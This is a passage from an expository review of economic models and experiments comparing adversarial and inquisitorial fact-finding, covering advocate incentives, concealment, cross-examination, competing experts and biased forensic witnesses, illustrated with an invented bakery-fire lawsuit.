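where ρ is the weight each puts on the reading (here 0.5), σ the standard deviation of their beliefs (2) and d the difference in opinion (2).

If an adviser's chance of finding a reading is proportional to what the reading is worth to them, and an adviser who agrees with the judge has a 20 per cent chance, then one who disagrees has a 50 per cent chance.

The drawback is that he hides some of what he finds. If he reported a reading of $30,000, the judge would award $40,000, but he thinks $50,000 would be right, so he says nothing. The judge suspects this and awards about $47,000 when he reports no reading. He then hides any reading between about $4,000 and $44,000. He reveals lower readings because $47,000 then seems too high even to him.

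An adviser who agrees with the judge removes 10 per cent of her expected squared error. One who disagrees would remove 25 per cent if he disclosed everything, and still removes about 20 per cent when he hides what he dislikes. These figures understate his value, because the judge's suspicion of silence gives him a further reason to search for evidence. Che and Kartik prove that an adviser whose opinion differs slightly from the judge's is better than one who fully agrees with her. The proof doesn't extend to large differences, which make the adviser search harder but also disclose less. If the adviser's effort were fixed, full agreement would be best, because disagreement would only lead him to hide evidence.

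The result concerns honest differences of opinion more than financial interests. An adviser who profits from high awards but shares the judge's estimate doesn't expect a reading to raise the award. If the judge will see the reading whatever it shows, the adviser has no more reason to look for it than a neutral adviser. Kim's bakery searches harder because it loses without evidence, so a finding can only help it. When the award can move in either direction, a party expects good and bad news to cancel out unless it can hide the bad news.

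A dissenting adviser falls between a neutral investigator and two advocates. The judge needs only one person and doesn't have to pay a bonus, but nobody exposes what he hides. She also has to keep the decision for herself, because if she delegates it to the adviser, he no longer needs to persuade her and loses his extra reason to search.

### Courts that ask for more evidence

A judge can leave the parties to search for evidence but still tell them what she needs. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) shows how this can move an adversarial court out of a bad pattern of behaviour. In the model, the aim is to encourage care, and the court holds a defendant liable when the evidence makes carelessness more likely than care, ignoring his general reputation.

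Suppose there are 100 careful manufacturers and 100 careless ones. After a fire, the only evidence a bakery can produce is a scorched valve, which turns up against 55 of the careful manufacturers and 45 of the careless ones. Four fifths of the careful manufacturers, and none of the careless ones, have records that prove their care, and presenting those records costs very little.

If the judge rules for the bakery unless the manufacturer answers, 44 careful manufacturers show their records and win. Of those that stay silent, 11 are careful and 45 are careless, so she is justified in holding them liable. But if everyone expects her to reject a claim supported only by a scorched valve, no manufacturer bothers to show its records. She then learns nothing from silence, and since 55 manufacturers are careful and 45 are careless, she is justified in rejecting the claim.

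Only the first pattern gives manufacturers a financial reason to be careful. Under it, a careless manufacturer pays in 45 cases out of 100 and a careful one in 11, so if the loss is $100,000, being careful reduces expected liability by $34,000. Under the second pattern, no manufacturer pays, so being careful saves nothing.

An active judge can announce that she will rule for the bakery unless the manufacturer shows its records. Manufacturers that have records then produce them, and the silence of the others justifies her ruling. Demougin and Fluet find that only the good pattern then remains. Unlike a general law on the burden of proof, her announcement can fit the details of each case. She doesn't need to search for anything herself, so the benefit doesn't depend on her diligence.

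Emons and Fluet give a condition for when a judge should let the parties decide whether to testify. Let F be the fixed cost of testifying and h the harm from an error of one unit, with the unit chosen so that exaggerating by one unit costs half a unit. A party testifies only if the average award would be wrong by more than F, so its testimony prevents harm of more than hF² and costs less than F + ½.

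Leaving the choice to the parties is better than hearing nobody if F + ½ is less than hF², and better than always summoning one party if F + ½ is greater than hF². Each condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### The conditions compared

The models seem to give opposite results for easy searches. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a lone investigator becomes more expensive as evidence becomes easier to find, while in Kim's, the court has the advantage when experts are cheap. The results differ because the neutral parties have different motives. Dewatripont and Tirole's investigator loses his fee when his findings cancel out, whereas Kim's judge only wants to be right. One therefore has to know the neutral party's incentives before applying either result.

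| Condition | Arrangement it favours | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay can depend only on the decision, and both sides often have good evidence | Two advocates | Dewatripont and Tirole |
| The paymaster can reward evidence directly | Neither; one investigator costs the same as two advocates | Tirole |
| Experts are cheap enough for a conscientious judge to appoint two | Neutral experts | Kim |
| Experts cost more than the judge will pay but less than a party will | Advocates for accuracy, though perhaps not for total cost | Kim |
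| Parties can conceal evidence, and the judge knows which side should have proof | Advocates, if a neutral investigator has no better access | Shin |
| Parties can conceal evidence, and an official can search as widely as both together | Neutral investigator | Iossa and Palumbo |
| Lying is cheap and the judge must rule for one side | Neutral investigator, if well informed | Vaccari |
| Exaggeration is costly, any award is possible and accuracy matters moderately | Advocates who choose whether to testify | Emons and Fluet |
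| One side can afford much less than the other | State-controlled investigation | Demougin and Deffains; Parisi |
| Means are equal and evidence scatters evenly between hard limits | Advocates | Kobayashi and Froeb |
| Evidence follows a bell curve and the investigator finds as much as the parties | Neutral investigator | Kobayashi and Froeb |
| The judge can't tell which interpretation fits better | Neutral expert | Froeb and colleagues |
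| Nobody can pay for effort or evidence, and there is only one adviser | An adviser who disagrees slightly with the judge | Che and Kartik |
| Parties hold back evidence because they expect the court to ignore it | Advocates before a judge who asks for more | Demougin and Fluet |

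## Who uncovers more hidden facts: laboratory tests

Models of the two procedures usually assume how much evidence the neutral party can get. Shin assumes that an arbitrator learns as much as an average party, while Iossa and Palumbo assume that an investigator can search as widely as both parties together. In a real dispute, access depends partly on who may question whom. If the manufacturer in the bakery case is hiding a report on a cracked valve, either the bakery's lawyer or the judge has to get the manufacturer to admit it. A few experimenters have staged small disputes in the laboratory to see which of the two is more likely to succeed.

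### A secret, and a clue to it

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published the main experiment of this kind in 2000, as *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. Two parties contested a stake, and a referee decided who should get it. The facts favoured one party, "Mr. Right". His opponent, "Mr. Wrong", held information that would have discredited his own case, so he had an incentive to hide it.

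The adversarial referee stayed passive until deciding, while the inquisitorial one ran the inquiry and heard the parties only as witnesses with an interest in the result. Block and colleagues compared how well each version revealed the hidden information and how accurate the referees' decisions were.

The experiment tested the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures under two conditions. When Mr. Right knew nothing about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more of the hidden information and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about what it was, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

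Most arguments for rival disclosure assume that the rival has much more than a clue. In the simplest case that follows from Milgrom and Roberts, the bakery has its own copy of the manufacturer's report and can show it to the judge. Mr. Right had no such copy and at best knew roughly what to ask about, but that was enough to reverse the ranking.

The American lawyer's power to demand documents can supply such a clue even when it doesn't supply proof. For example, a box of internal emails may mention trouble with the March batch. A party without that power is closer to the first condition, where the adversarial arrangement did worse, so a country that adopted adversarial trials without it could uncover fewer hidden facts than it would with a neutral investigator.

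### Why a clue helps the advocate more than the judge

Hostile questioning is risky for an advocate, and a clue improves the odds of success. Suppose the manufacturer's secret concerns one of 20 topics, such as pressure tests, customer complaints or a change of supplier. The manufacturer must answer direct questions truthfully but doesn't have to volunteer anything, and the bakery's advocate has time to ask about five topics. The judge will award the bakery $100,000 if the secret comes out; otherwise she will split the loss and award $50,000. Each question that misses lets the manufacturer's witness sound candid, which reduces the bakery's award by $5,000.

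If the bakery's lawyer has no clue about where to look, five questions have a 25 per cent chance of exposing the secret. That chance is worth $12,500 to the bakery, but on average 4.25 questions will miss, at a cost of $21,250, so the lawyer does better to ask nothing. If a clue narrows the search to four topics, the lawyer is certain to find the secret, with 1.5 misses on average. The bakery gains $50,000, and the misses cost $7,500.

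A judge who only wants to be right asks all five questions, however likely each answer is, because an answer that clears the manufacturer is as useful to her as one that incriminates it.

| What the bakery knows | Does its lawyer ask? | Chance that the lawyer exposes the secret | Chance that a questioning judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (20 possible topics) | No | 0 | 25% |
| A vague clue (10 topics left) | Yes | 50% | 25% |
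| A good clue (4 topics left) | Yes | 100% | 25% |

With these numbers, the lawyer will ask whenever the clue leaves fewer than 13 topics, so even a fairly vague clue is enough.

The judge's chance stays at 25 per cent because only the bakery has the clue. If the bakery gave her the clue and she believed it, she would do as well as the lawyer. But the manufacturer can also give her a hint, pointing to the bakery's maintenance, and she doesn't yet know which party to trust. The bakery's lawyer knows that the bakery has nothing to hide, and so can ignore the misleading hint.

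This explanation fits the reversal that Block and colleagues found, but their result doesn't prove it. A clue may also have made Mr. Right more persistent by convincing him there was something to find. If the first explanation is correct, a court could do well under both conditions by having the judge ask her questions first and then letting each party add its own. The experiment compared only procedures in which either the parties or the referee had complete control.

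### Disputes in which nothing decisive emerged

When the hidden fact did not come out, the referee had to decide without it. Shin's argument for the adversarial procedure concerns such disputes, where the judge can hold silence against the party that should have had proof. Block and Parker (2000) tested this in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* and found that decision makers didn't reason as Shin's theory requires. The published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), used a subset of the data from the earlier experiment. When the fact stayed hidden, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate.

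However, the experiment may not have tested Shin's reasoning well, because his judge has to know which party is more likely to have proof. In these disputes, the better-informed party was the one who deserved to lose, so a referee who could identify that party would already know who should lose. The result is better evidence about how people decide when they can't tell who knows more than about how they would treat, for example, a manufacturer that obviously keeps test records.

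The two procedures left different disputes unresolved, so the two groups of referees were also judging different sets of cases. A referee who had questioned both parties may have noticed an evasive answer even if she never learned the secret, which would explain her greater accuracy. But if her questions had already exposed the clumsy liars, only the skilled ones would remain, and her unresolved disputes would be harder than the passive referee's. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions.

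Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that advocacy favours the status quo fared better, since Block and Parker found that decision makers in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one. The finding supports the prediction more than the explanation behind it, that advocates hide evidence. A decision maker who has heard two conflicting stories, and wasn't allowed to ask about either, may split the stake simply because that seems safe.

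This habit of splitting the stake also affects how one should measure accuracy. Suppose Mr. Right deserves all of a $100 stake. An equal split is always $50 wrong. A referee who awards everything to one party and picks the right one 60 per cent of the time is $100 wrong in the other 40 per cent of disputes, so her average error is $40. But if harm rises with the square of the error, as Emons and Fluet assume, the split does less harm whenever she would pick the right party less than 75 per cent of the time. A tendency to split can therefore make a procedure less accurate on average but still safer for a society that particularly dislikes large mistakes.

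### Who keeps searching when the evidence is unfavourable

Somebody already knew Mr. Wrong's secret, but *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) examines an earlier stage, when lawyers must still spend time and effort to find facts. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a stabbing case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, meet in a tavern to discuss their gambling. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws an object towards him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue is whether Adams was justified.

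Each student had five chances to buy facts with points that they believed would partly determine their pay. Each additional fact cost more than the last, much as a real lawyer pays more to get distant evidence than evidence close at hand. The students then chose which facts to send to the judge.

Half of the students were advocates, who represented one of the two men and believed that a favourable verdict would increase their pay. The other half were neutral. The experimenters instructed them to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. Each student was told whether the attorney on the other side was an advocate or neutral. The experimenters also controlled the facts, so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of those a student found favoured a particular side, which for an advocate was the client's.

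| Share of facts favouring the side | Facts bought by neutral students | Facts bought by advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Overall, the two groups searched about equally hard, with advocates buying 21.7 facts on average and neutral students 22.0. Advocates bought significantly more, by 28 per cent, only when the evidence was running against their clients. The other differences in the table were small enough to be due to chance.

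Lind and colleagues attribute the pattern to the students' different reasons to stop investigating. A neutral student could stop once he was confident about what had happened, while an advocate needed enough facts to win, which took longer to find if three out of four favoured the other side.

Beniers and colleagues worried about the opposite, that an advocate whose opponent is ahead will give up unless whoever pays him also rewards him for preserving the status quo. The difference is probably due to the kind of evidence. In their model, once a valve is proved faulty, the manufacturer can no longer win outright, however much its engineer finds. The stabbing case involves many small facts, none decisive, so the side that is behind can still hope to catch up. An advocate's persistence may therefore depend on whether he believes the next fact could change the result.

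The neutral students' effort is harder for the economic models to explain. Facts cost them points, and no verdict could earn the points back, so a student who cared only about money would have bought nothing. But they bought as many facts as the advocates. This is evidence against the assumption that people won't search without a stake in the result, at least for one case in a laboratory where the experimenters had just asked for a fair decision.

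### What the judge would have seen

Neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found, while advocates held back almost everything that hurt their clients. Lind and colleagues later paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both sides. In each pair of figures in the next table, the first is the share of facts favouring the weaker side or, if only one attorney was an advocate, the advocate's side.

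| Facts found | Shown by two neutral students | Shown by one advocate and one neutral student | Shown by two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 | About 50–50 |
| 25–75 | About 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

Two advocates left a balanced case balanced but made a lopsided one look closer than it was, mainly because the weaker side bought more facts. Advocates with a weak case who faced an opponent bought 27.5 facts, of which about 6.9 were favourable, while their opponents bought 17.0, of which about 12.8 were favourable. These figures alone would give the weaker side 35 per cent of the favourable facts, close to the 36 per cent in the table. Concealment doesn't explain the shift. If both sides had bought the same number of facts and shown only the favourable ones, the judge would still have seen a ratio of 25 to 75, because the same proportion of each side's facts would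 have been missing.

A neutral opponent reports both sides roughly as he found them, so he doesn't correct an advocate's omissions the way an opposing advocate does. The advocate adds facts for one side only, so the total favours that side. If 75 per cent of the facts favoured the advocate's client, 88 per cent of the facts the judge would have seen did. Lind and colleagues compare this combination to German criminal courts of the time, where the defence lawyer served the client but the prosecutor was less of an advocate than an American one. They suggest that the combination suits a society that always wants to give the accused an advantage.

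The researchers see the shift produced by two advocates as a safeguard against unrepresentative evidence. If the first witnesses happen to favour one side, the other side's extra work corrects the impression, whereas neutral investigators pass on the skewed evidence. They also recognise the drawback that a party with a truly strong case can't show its full strength.

Suppose the attorneys have found a 25–75 split. If the evidence as a whole is balanced, two advocates reduce the error in what the judge sees from 25 percentage points to 14. If it really is 25–75, they introduce an error of 11 points. Advocates therefore give the more accurate picture on average only if more than half of the cases that look this lopsided are really balanced. The experiment can't measure how often that happens, because the experimenters fixed the share of favourable facts. A student who kept searching could buy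 more facts for the weaker side but could never discover that the early evidence had been misleading.

Using opposing advocates also did not increase the number of different facts the judge would have seen. In lopsided cases, two advocates together bought 44.5 facts and presented 18.1 different ones, while two neutral students bought 42.5 and presented 19.9. The difference in the number presented could easily be due to chance. Advocates presented fewer facts than they bought because they hid some. The neutral pairs drew on a common pool, so much of their shortfall was probably due to duplication. If so, one neutral student could have supplied nearly as much evidence as two with half the effort.

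Surprisingly, advocates who believed they faced another advocate were slightly less selective about the facts they sent than those who believed they faced a neutral attorney. Lind and colleagues doubt that this was candour, because the student advocates who most overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their clients also tended to send more unfavourable facts. This suggests that they had misread damaging facts as helpful.

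No real judge received any of these facts, and Lind and colleagues report no verdicts. They formed the pairs afterwards, so no advocate could respond to what the opponent had found. The experiment therefore measures search and disclosure but not rebuttal, from which defenders of the adversarial procedure expect much of its benefit.

### Competing experts and larger stakes

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, come closer to testing how competition affects the person who decides. They asked whether competition leads experts to make truthful statements and helps jurors learn from them. Competing experts did help the subjects make better decisions. The experimenters had expected otherwise, based on models of cheap talk, in which speakers can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. The result also fits the effect of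 the clue, since an expert has some idea of what a rival expert is leaving out. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge who questioned the experts herself would have learned more.

There is little evidence on questioning. In 2022, the economists who ran the Lausanne experiment on litigation spending listed four earlier laboratory comparisons of the two procedures. Two were the study by Block and colleagues and the later analysis of part of its data, and another concerned bias in judges. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of the clue with new participants, so an important result for choosing between the procedures rests on one set of sessions.

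Larger stakes could change the results in both directions. A law student can be conscientious about one stabbing case, but an examining magistrate has to stay conscientious through years of such cases on the same salary. A lawyer who will receive a third of a $100,000 award also has far more to gain from a 27th fact than a student spending points. For both reasons, advocates should search harder, relative to neutral investigators, than they did in the laboratory. But the manufacturer would also have much more to lose from an honest answer, so neither the bakery's lawyer nor the judge could rely on getting one.

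## Whether a judge can correct for one-sided evidence

The advocates in the stabbing experiment held back almost everything that hurt their clients. Advocates' extra searching is worth paying for only if the judge, or something else, can correct for what they leave out.

### Jurors who only count

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which the litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury a selection of it. The jurors naively treat the selection as a random sample, and they are biased by beliefs they held before the trial. They still reach the decision that full information would justify, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Milgrom and Roberts also relied on rivals to protect a naive judge, but assumed the rivals already had the facts.

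An invented example shows how a bias can be cancelled out by how much effort the parties choose to make. Suppose the faulty valve deserves 60 per cent of the blame for the bakery's $100,000 loss. Each test on the wreckage points to the valve six times in ten and to poor maintenance otherwise. A test costs either party $1,200, and each party shows only the results that help it. The jurors count the results they see and divide the loss in proportion.

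A helpful result costs the bakery $2,000 on average, because six tests in ten favor it, and costs the manufacturer $3,000, because only four in ten do. Each party keeps testing until another helpful result would cost more than the party would gain from the change in the award. Both stop after about 20 tests. The bakery shows the jurors its 12 helpful results and the manufacturer shows its 8, so they award $60,000, the correct amount.

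Now suppose the jurors distrust bakeries and start as if they had already seen five results against this one. The manufacturer responds by showing three results instead of eight, which saves it $15,000 in testing. The jurors' total is still 12 to 8, so the award doesn't change.

| Jurors' initial bias against the bakery | Results the bakery shows | Results the manufacturer shows | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
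| None | 12 | 8 | $60,000 |
| Equal to 5 results | 12 | 3 | $60,000 |
| Equal to 10 results | 12.4 | 0 | $55,300 |
| Equal to 20 results | 11.6 | 0 | $36,800 |

The last two rows show why both litigants have to produce evidence. Once the bias is worth more than eight results, the manufacturer has no testing left to cut, and the remaining bias lowers the award.

The example also works only if the two parties have equal costs and equal stakes. If the manufacturer has its own laboratory and pays only $600 per test, it runs about 41 tests and shows 16 results. The bakery still shows 12, and the award falls to about $43,000. The jurors could correct for this if they knew how many tests each party had run. The bakery's 12 helpful results out of 20 and the manufacturer's 16 out of 41 both imply that the valve deserves about 60 per cent of the blame.

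Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that critics may exaggerate the harm done by biased jurors and simple rules of thumb. Their conclusion is reasonable when the bias is mild and the parties are evenly matched. It is less reassuring when the evidence is hard to understand, because the jurors in the model know which side each piece of evidence favors.

### Less bias and more accuracy

Fuller expected advocates to reduce bias in a different way, by keeping the judge from settling on a theory too early. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested his idea experimentally in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972) and reported that adversarial presentation counteracted the bias people brought to a case. Damaska objected that nobody can say which procedure leads to the truth more reliably without first asking what the truth is about. A court deciding whether a man was justified in stabbing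 his friend must weigh values as well as facts, unlike one deciding whether a valve cracked.

Reducing a judge's bias also doesn't necessarily make her more accurate. If valves cause 70 per cent of bakery fires, a judge who leans towards blaming the valve is using relevant information, and she loses the benefit of it under a procedure that returns her to even odds. Lind and colleagues later found that two advocates make lopsided evidence look more balanced. That would move a judge towards even odds whether her initial opinion came from prejudice or experience.

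### Two experts with opposite interests

Jurors who count results know that the results are real, but the people studied in *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) couldn't be sure of that. In this experiment with competing experts, mentioned in the previous section, 324 students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

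For each problem, the experimenters showed two participants the correct answer and asked them to act as experts. Each expert told the other participants, the students, which answer to choose, and was free to lie. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's pay was the reverse. The students knew that one expert earned money when they answered correctly, but not which one.

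In theory, the students should have ignored both experts. With competition alone, they were 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students who worked without experts, but the margin of error just included zero. The gain in earnings wasn't statistically significant either, although one regression did find a significant gain in accuracy. The evidence that competition helps by itself is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

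The benefit came mainly from problems on which both experts told the truth. Their doing so raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 percentage points, apparently because students trusted experts who agreed. That trust was usually justified, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice. But the benefit also required the hostile expert to tell the truth against his own interest, which a professional witness with more at stake might do less often.

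The experimenters then added safeguards. In some sessions, experts paid a penalty for each lie. In others, the experimenters checked the statements, always or half the time, and replaced false ones with the correct answer. In a third set of sessions, the experts gave reasons and replied to each other, with up to three turns each.

| Safeguard added to competition | Change in experts' truthfulness, compared with competition alone | Change in correct answers, compared with no experts |
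|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 points | +56 points |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| Checking half the time | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Checking half the time, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Checking every time | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

A $1 penalty made experts about as truthful as a $15 penalty, although a hostile expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 students. On easy problems, a lie would fool few students and still cost the expert $1. A small penalty may therefore be enough where the judge can often work out the answer herself, but this result doesn't show that a small penalty would deter a witness in a $100,000 lawsuit.

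The exchange of reasons is better evidence in favor of using advocates. The hostile expert lied every time and the friendly expert never did, so the students always heard conflicting answers. Their decisions still improved by 44 points, because the reasons helped them work out which answer was right. Unlike the penalties and checks, exchanging reasons didn't require an official who already knew the truth.

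Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reformers should strengthen the safeguards in adversarial courts instead of switching to an inquisitorial system. However, they didn't test a neutral expert. In the closest condition, they checked every statement, which guaranteed that students heard the correct answer twice. The results were similar to those with the $15 penalty.

The gains also differed between students. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, divided the participants by their SAT mathematics scores. Without experts, the lower-scoring half earned an estimated 9 cents per problem and the higher-scoring half earned 16. With competition alone, the figures were 7 and 19 cents, so the lower-scoring half gained nothing from hearing both experts. A $15 penalty brought the two groups almost level, at 35 and 36 cents.

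Exchanging reasons also closed the gap between the groups, but students still did worse on difficult problems than on easy ones. An argument can help someone recognise a correct answer they couldn't have found alone, but only if they can follow the argument. This limit also matters for judges of AI arguments.

Real scientific evidence is usually harder to check than a school mathematics problem. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors, reports that cross-examination doesn't seem to help them notice flawed methods. Testimony from an opposing expert appears to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without helping them tell good methods from bad. If the bakery's engineer used a sound method, the bakery could lose a case it should have won because of this scepticism.

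### Choosing between two accounts

Experts may also agree on the measurements and disagree only about what they mean, as in the model by Froeb and colleagues described earlier. Their worked example shows how the parties exaggerate.

In dollars, the example has two pieces of evidence, one suggesting damages of $20,000 and the other $50,000, on a scale from zero to $100,000. The best-fitting interpretation puts damages at $34,900. Each party proposes a figure and says how widely evidence of this kind tends to vary.

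| | Proposed damages | Claim about the evidence | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | $50,700 | It varies widely | 43% |
| Manufacturer | $25,300 | It is fairly precise | 57% |

The evidence favours low damages, so the bakery says the evidence is unreliable. If such evidence varies widely, a high figure remains plausible despite two low readings. Froeb and colleagues call this an "obfuscation strategy". The manufacturer has the opposite incentive and proposes a figure closer to the evidence.

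On average, the court awards $36,200, which is only $1,300 too high. But if it has to choose one of the two figures, each award is either $15,800 too high or $9,600 too low. In this example, having to choose causes much larger errors than the bias does. A court that weighted the two figures by their plausibility would award $36,200 every time, and the parties would have no reason to change their proposals.

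The court in this example weighs the two accounts as Bayes' rule requires when both are equally likely at the start. Its reasoning is correct if one of the two accounts must be true, but the parties chose these accounts to help their own cases, and a neutral expert could suggest a third.

The evidence here is already complete, so the parties can't offset a bias by changing how hard they search. In the trial in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, by contrast, a party favoured by the jurors' bias responds by producing less evidence.

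### How cross-examination moves mistakes

Cross-examination is supposed to help the judge discover what a witness has left out. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi model both effects in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (2026).

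In the bakery case, the valve is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and neither party knows which. An engineer's report always exists and is right seven times in ten. In half of the disputes, a laboratory record also exists and settles whether the valve was faulty. Each party decides how hard to search, and a successful search finds all the evidence that exists. The parties can hide evidence but not forge it, and the bakery bears the burden of proof.

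Out of 1,000 disputes in which the bakery's search succeeds, there are 250 in which the report favours the bakery and no laboratory record exists. In another 75, the report favours the bakery but the record proves the valve was sound, so the bakery shows only the report. The manufacturer finds the record in about 38 of these 75 disputes and wins. In the other 37, the judge sees only the report and doesn't know the bakery is hiding the record.

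The judge therefore sees an unanswered report in 287 disputes. The bakery deserves to win 175 of them, or 61 per cent, so she rules for it every time and is wrong in 112.

Suppose the manufacturer's lawyer can now question the bakery's engineer about whether he has left anything out. A witness who is hiding the record is more likely to give a damaging answer, but an honest witness sometimes does too. The lawyer wants as many witnesses as possible to give damaging answers, but the judge will ignore those answers if his questions are too crude. He therefore chooses questions for which a damaging answer leaves her at exactly even odds. That is enough for the manufacturer to win because the bakery bears the burden of proof.

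Under one of the sets of possible questions that Fluet and Lanzi consider, if both parties search as hard as before, 29 per cent of honest witnesses and 78 per cent of dishonest ones would fail cross-examination. That makes about 102 failures, 51 in disputes the bakery deserved to win and 51 in disputes it deserved to lose. Cross-examination thus causes 51 wrong rulings for the manufacturer and prevents 51 wrong rulings for the bakery.

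The total number of mistakes stays the same only if the parties search as hard as before. But the bakery now has less to gain from finding a favourable report, because it may lose even with one. The manufacturer can win by questioning the engineer, so it has less reason to look for the record. The next table shows what happens once both parties adjust.

| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination, then re-examination |
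|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bakery finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Chance that the manufacturer finds it | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Honest witnesses who fail | – | 44% | 5% |
| Dishonest witnesses who fail | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct decisions | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence herself would be right 85 per cent of the time. Cross-examination alone moves her accuracy further below 85 per cent, even though she understands exactly how the lawyer chose his questions.

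Re-examination lets the bakery's lawyer question the engineer again after he has failed under cross-examination. She can ask what the manufacturer's lawyer avoided, which restores the credibility of witnesses who failed on weak grounds. The manufacturer's lawyer expects this and asks only questions whose damaging answers will hold up under re-examination. Among 1,000 bakeries that have found the evidence, questioning with re-examination allowed prevents about 28 wrong rulings for the bakery and causes about 8 wrong rulings against it.

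The judge would learn just as much by asking the questions herself, provided she could ask everything the lawyers could. In a dispute over sexual assault hearings at American universities, one proposal was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. The model supports this kind of control over partisan questioning, but it leaves out the distress that questioning may cause and its effect on whether people report assaults.

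### Why the overall effect is uncertain

Even with re-examination, the bakery searches less than it would if nobody could question its witness. Decisions improve if the judge learns enough from the questioning to make up for the lost evidence. In the table, she does, but the gain is only 0.6 percentage points.

Fluet and Lanzi also calculate results for a second set of possible questions, which by a common measure is as good as the first at separating honest witnesses from dishonest ones. But with these questions, witnesses more often appear to be hiding something. Cross-examination alone reduces the share of correct decisions to 71.7 per cent. Adding re-examination raises it to 76.0 per cent, which is still slightly lower than with no questioning.

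The figures are illustrations, not estimates from courts, so they can't show which result is more common. The model's more reliable lesson is that partisan questioning needs a reply or some neutral control. This holds even when lawyers are scrupulous, for example if the manufacturer's lawyer refuses to question a witness he knows has hidden nothing.

Both parties usually spend less on searching for evidence when they expect cross-examination, so a court might accept slightly less accurate decisions in return for cheaper trials. The saving shrinks if preparing the questions is expensive.

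The judge in the model also knows how often honest witnesses fail, which is a lot to assume. If she took every failure as proof of concealment, the manufacturer's lawyer could ask questions that almost any witness would fail. But a judge who would otherwise never suspect concealment could learn more from good questioning than the judge in the model does. Cross-examination could therefore help or harm a naive judge more than a sophisticated one.

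### What the judge has to be able to do

Replacing jurors with professional judges wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* warns that both may struggle to understand expert evidence and resolve conflicts between experts. The case for advocates therefore depends partly on how much a court can help an ordinary judge.

Several useful changes don't require the judge to have scientific training. The court can make each party disclose how many tests it ran, so that the judge knows how selectively it reported the results. It can let the judge award an amount between the two claims. It can also require the experts to respond to each other's reasons, and let a witness explain a damaging answer before the judge decides what it means.

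These changes don't help much if the judge can't follow the experts' reasons even after both have explained them. The advocates may find more evidence than a neutral investigator would, but she can't use it. Appointing a neutral expert would save her from choosing between two arguments she doesn't understand, but she would be no better at judging whether his argument was right. She would have to rely on how the court selected him, what he was paid for, and whether anyone capable of finding his mistakes had a reason to look for them.

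## Hired experts, appointed lawyers and paid auditors: field evidence

A judge who can't follow an expert's reasoning has to rely on how the expert was chosen and paid. Experiments with students reveal little about how selection and pay affect testimony, because a student who plays an advocate for an hour has no clients to keep. Nobody has randomly assigned adversarial procedure to some courts and inquisitorial procedure to others, but researchers have studied working professionals in three settings. Each setting bears on one assumption in the models: that hired experts distort evidence, that an advocate's effort depends on his pay, or that a neutral investigator reports truthfully. The US patent office, which uses both an adversarial and an inquisitorial procedure, provides a fourth, weaker comparison.

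### Experts who know which side hired them

Some American states can keep a sex offender confined after his prison sentence if a court considers him likely to offend again. Psychologists and psychiatrists who testify in these cases score the offender on standard risk-assessment instruments. Data from real cases suggest that experts favour the side that hires them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such data can't show why. Prosecutors may choose experts who have always seen offenders as dangerous, or an impartial expert may drift towards his client's view once hired.

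*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) separated the two explanations by taking the choice of expert away from the lawyers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the tests in exchange for agreeing to do some paid consulting. They then paid 108 experts to score the same four offenders from real case records, leading some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

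Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, as one would expect if distortion depends on how much discretion the expert has. An expert has far more room to help his client when rating a man's remorse than when counting his previous convictions.

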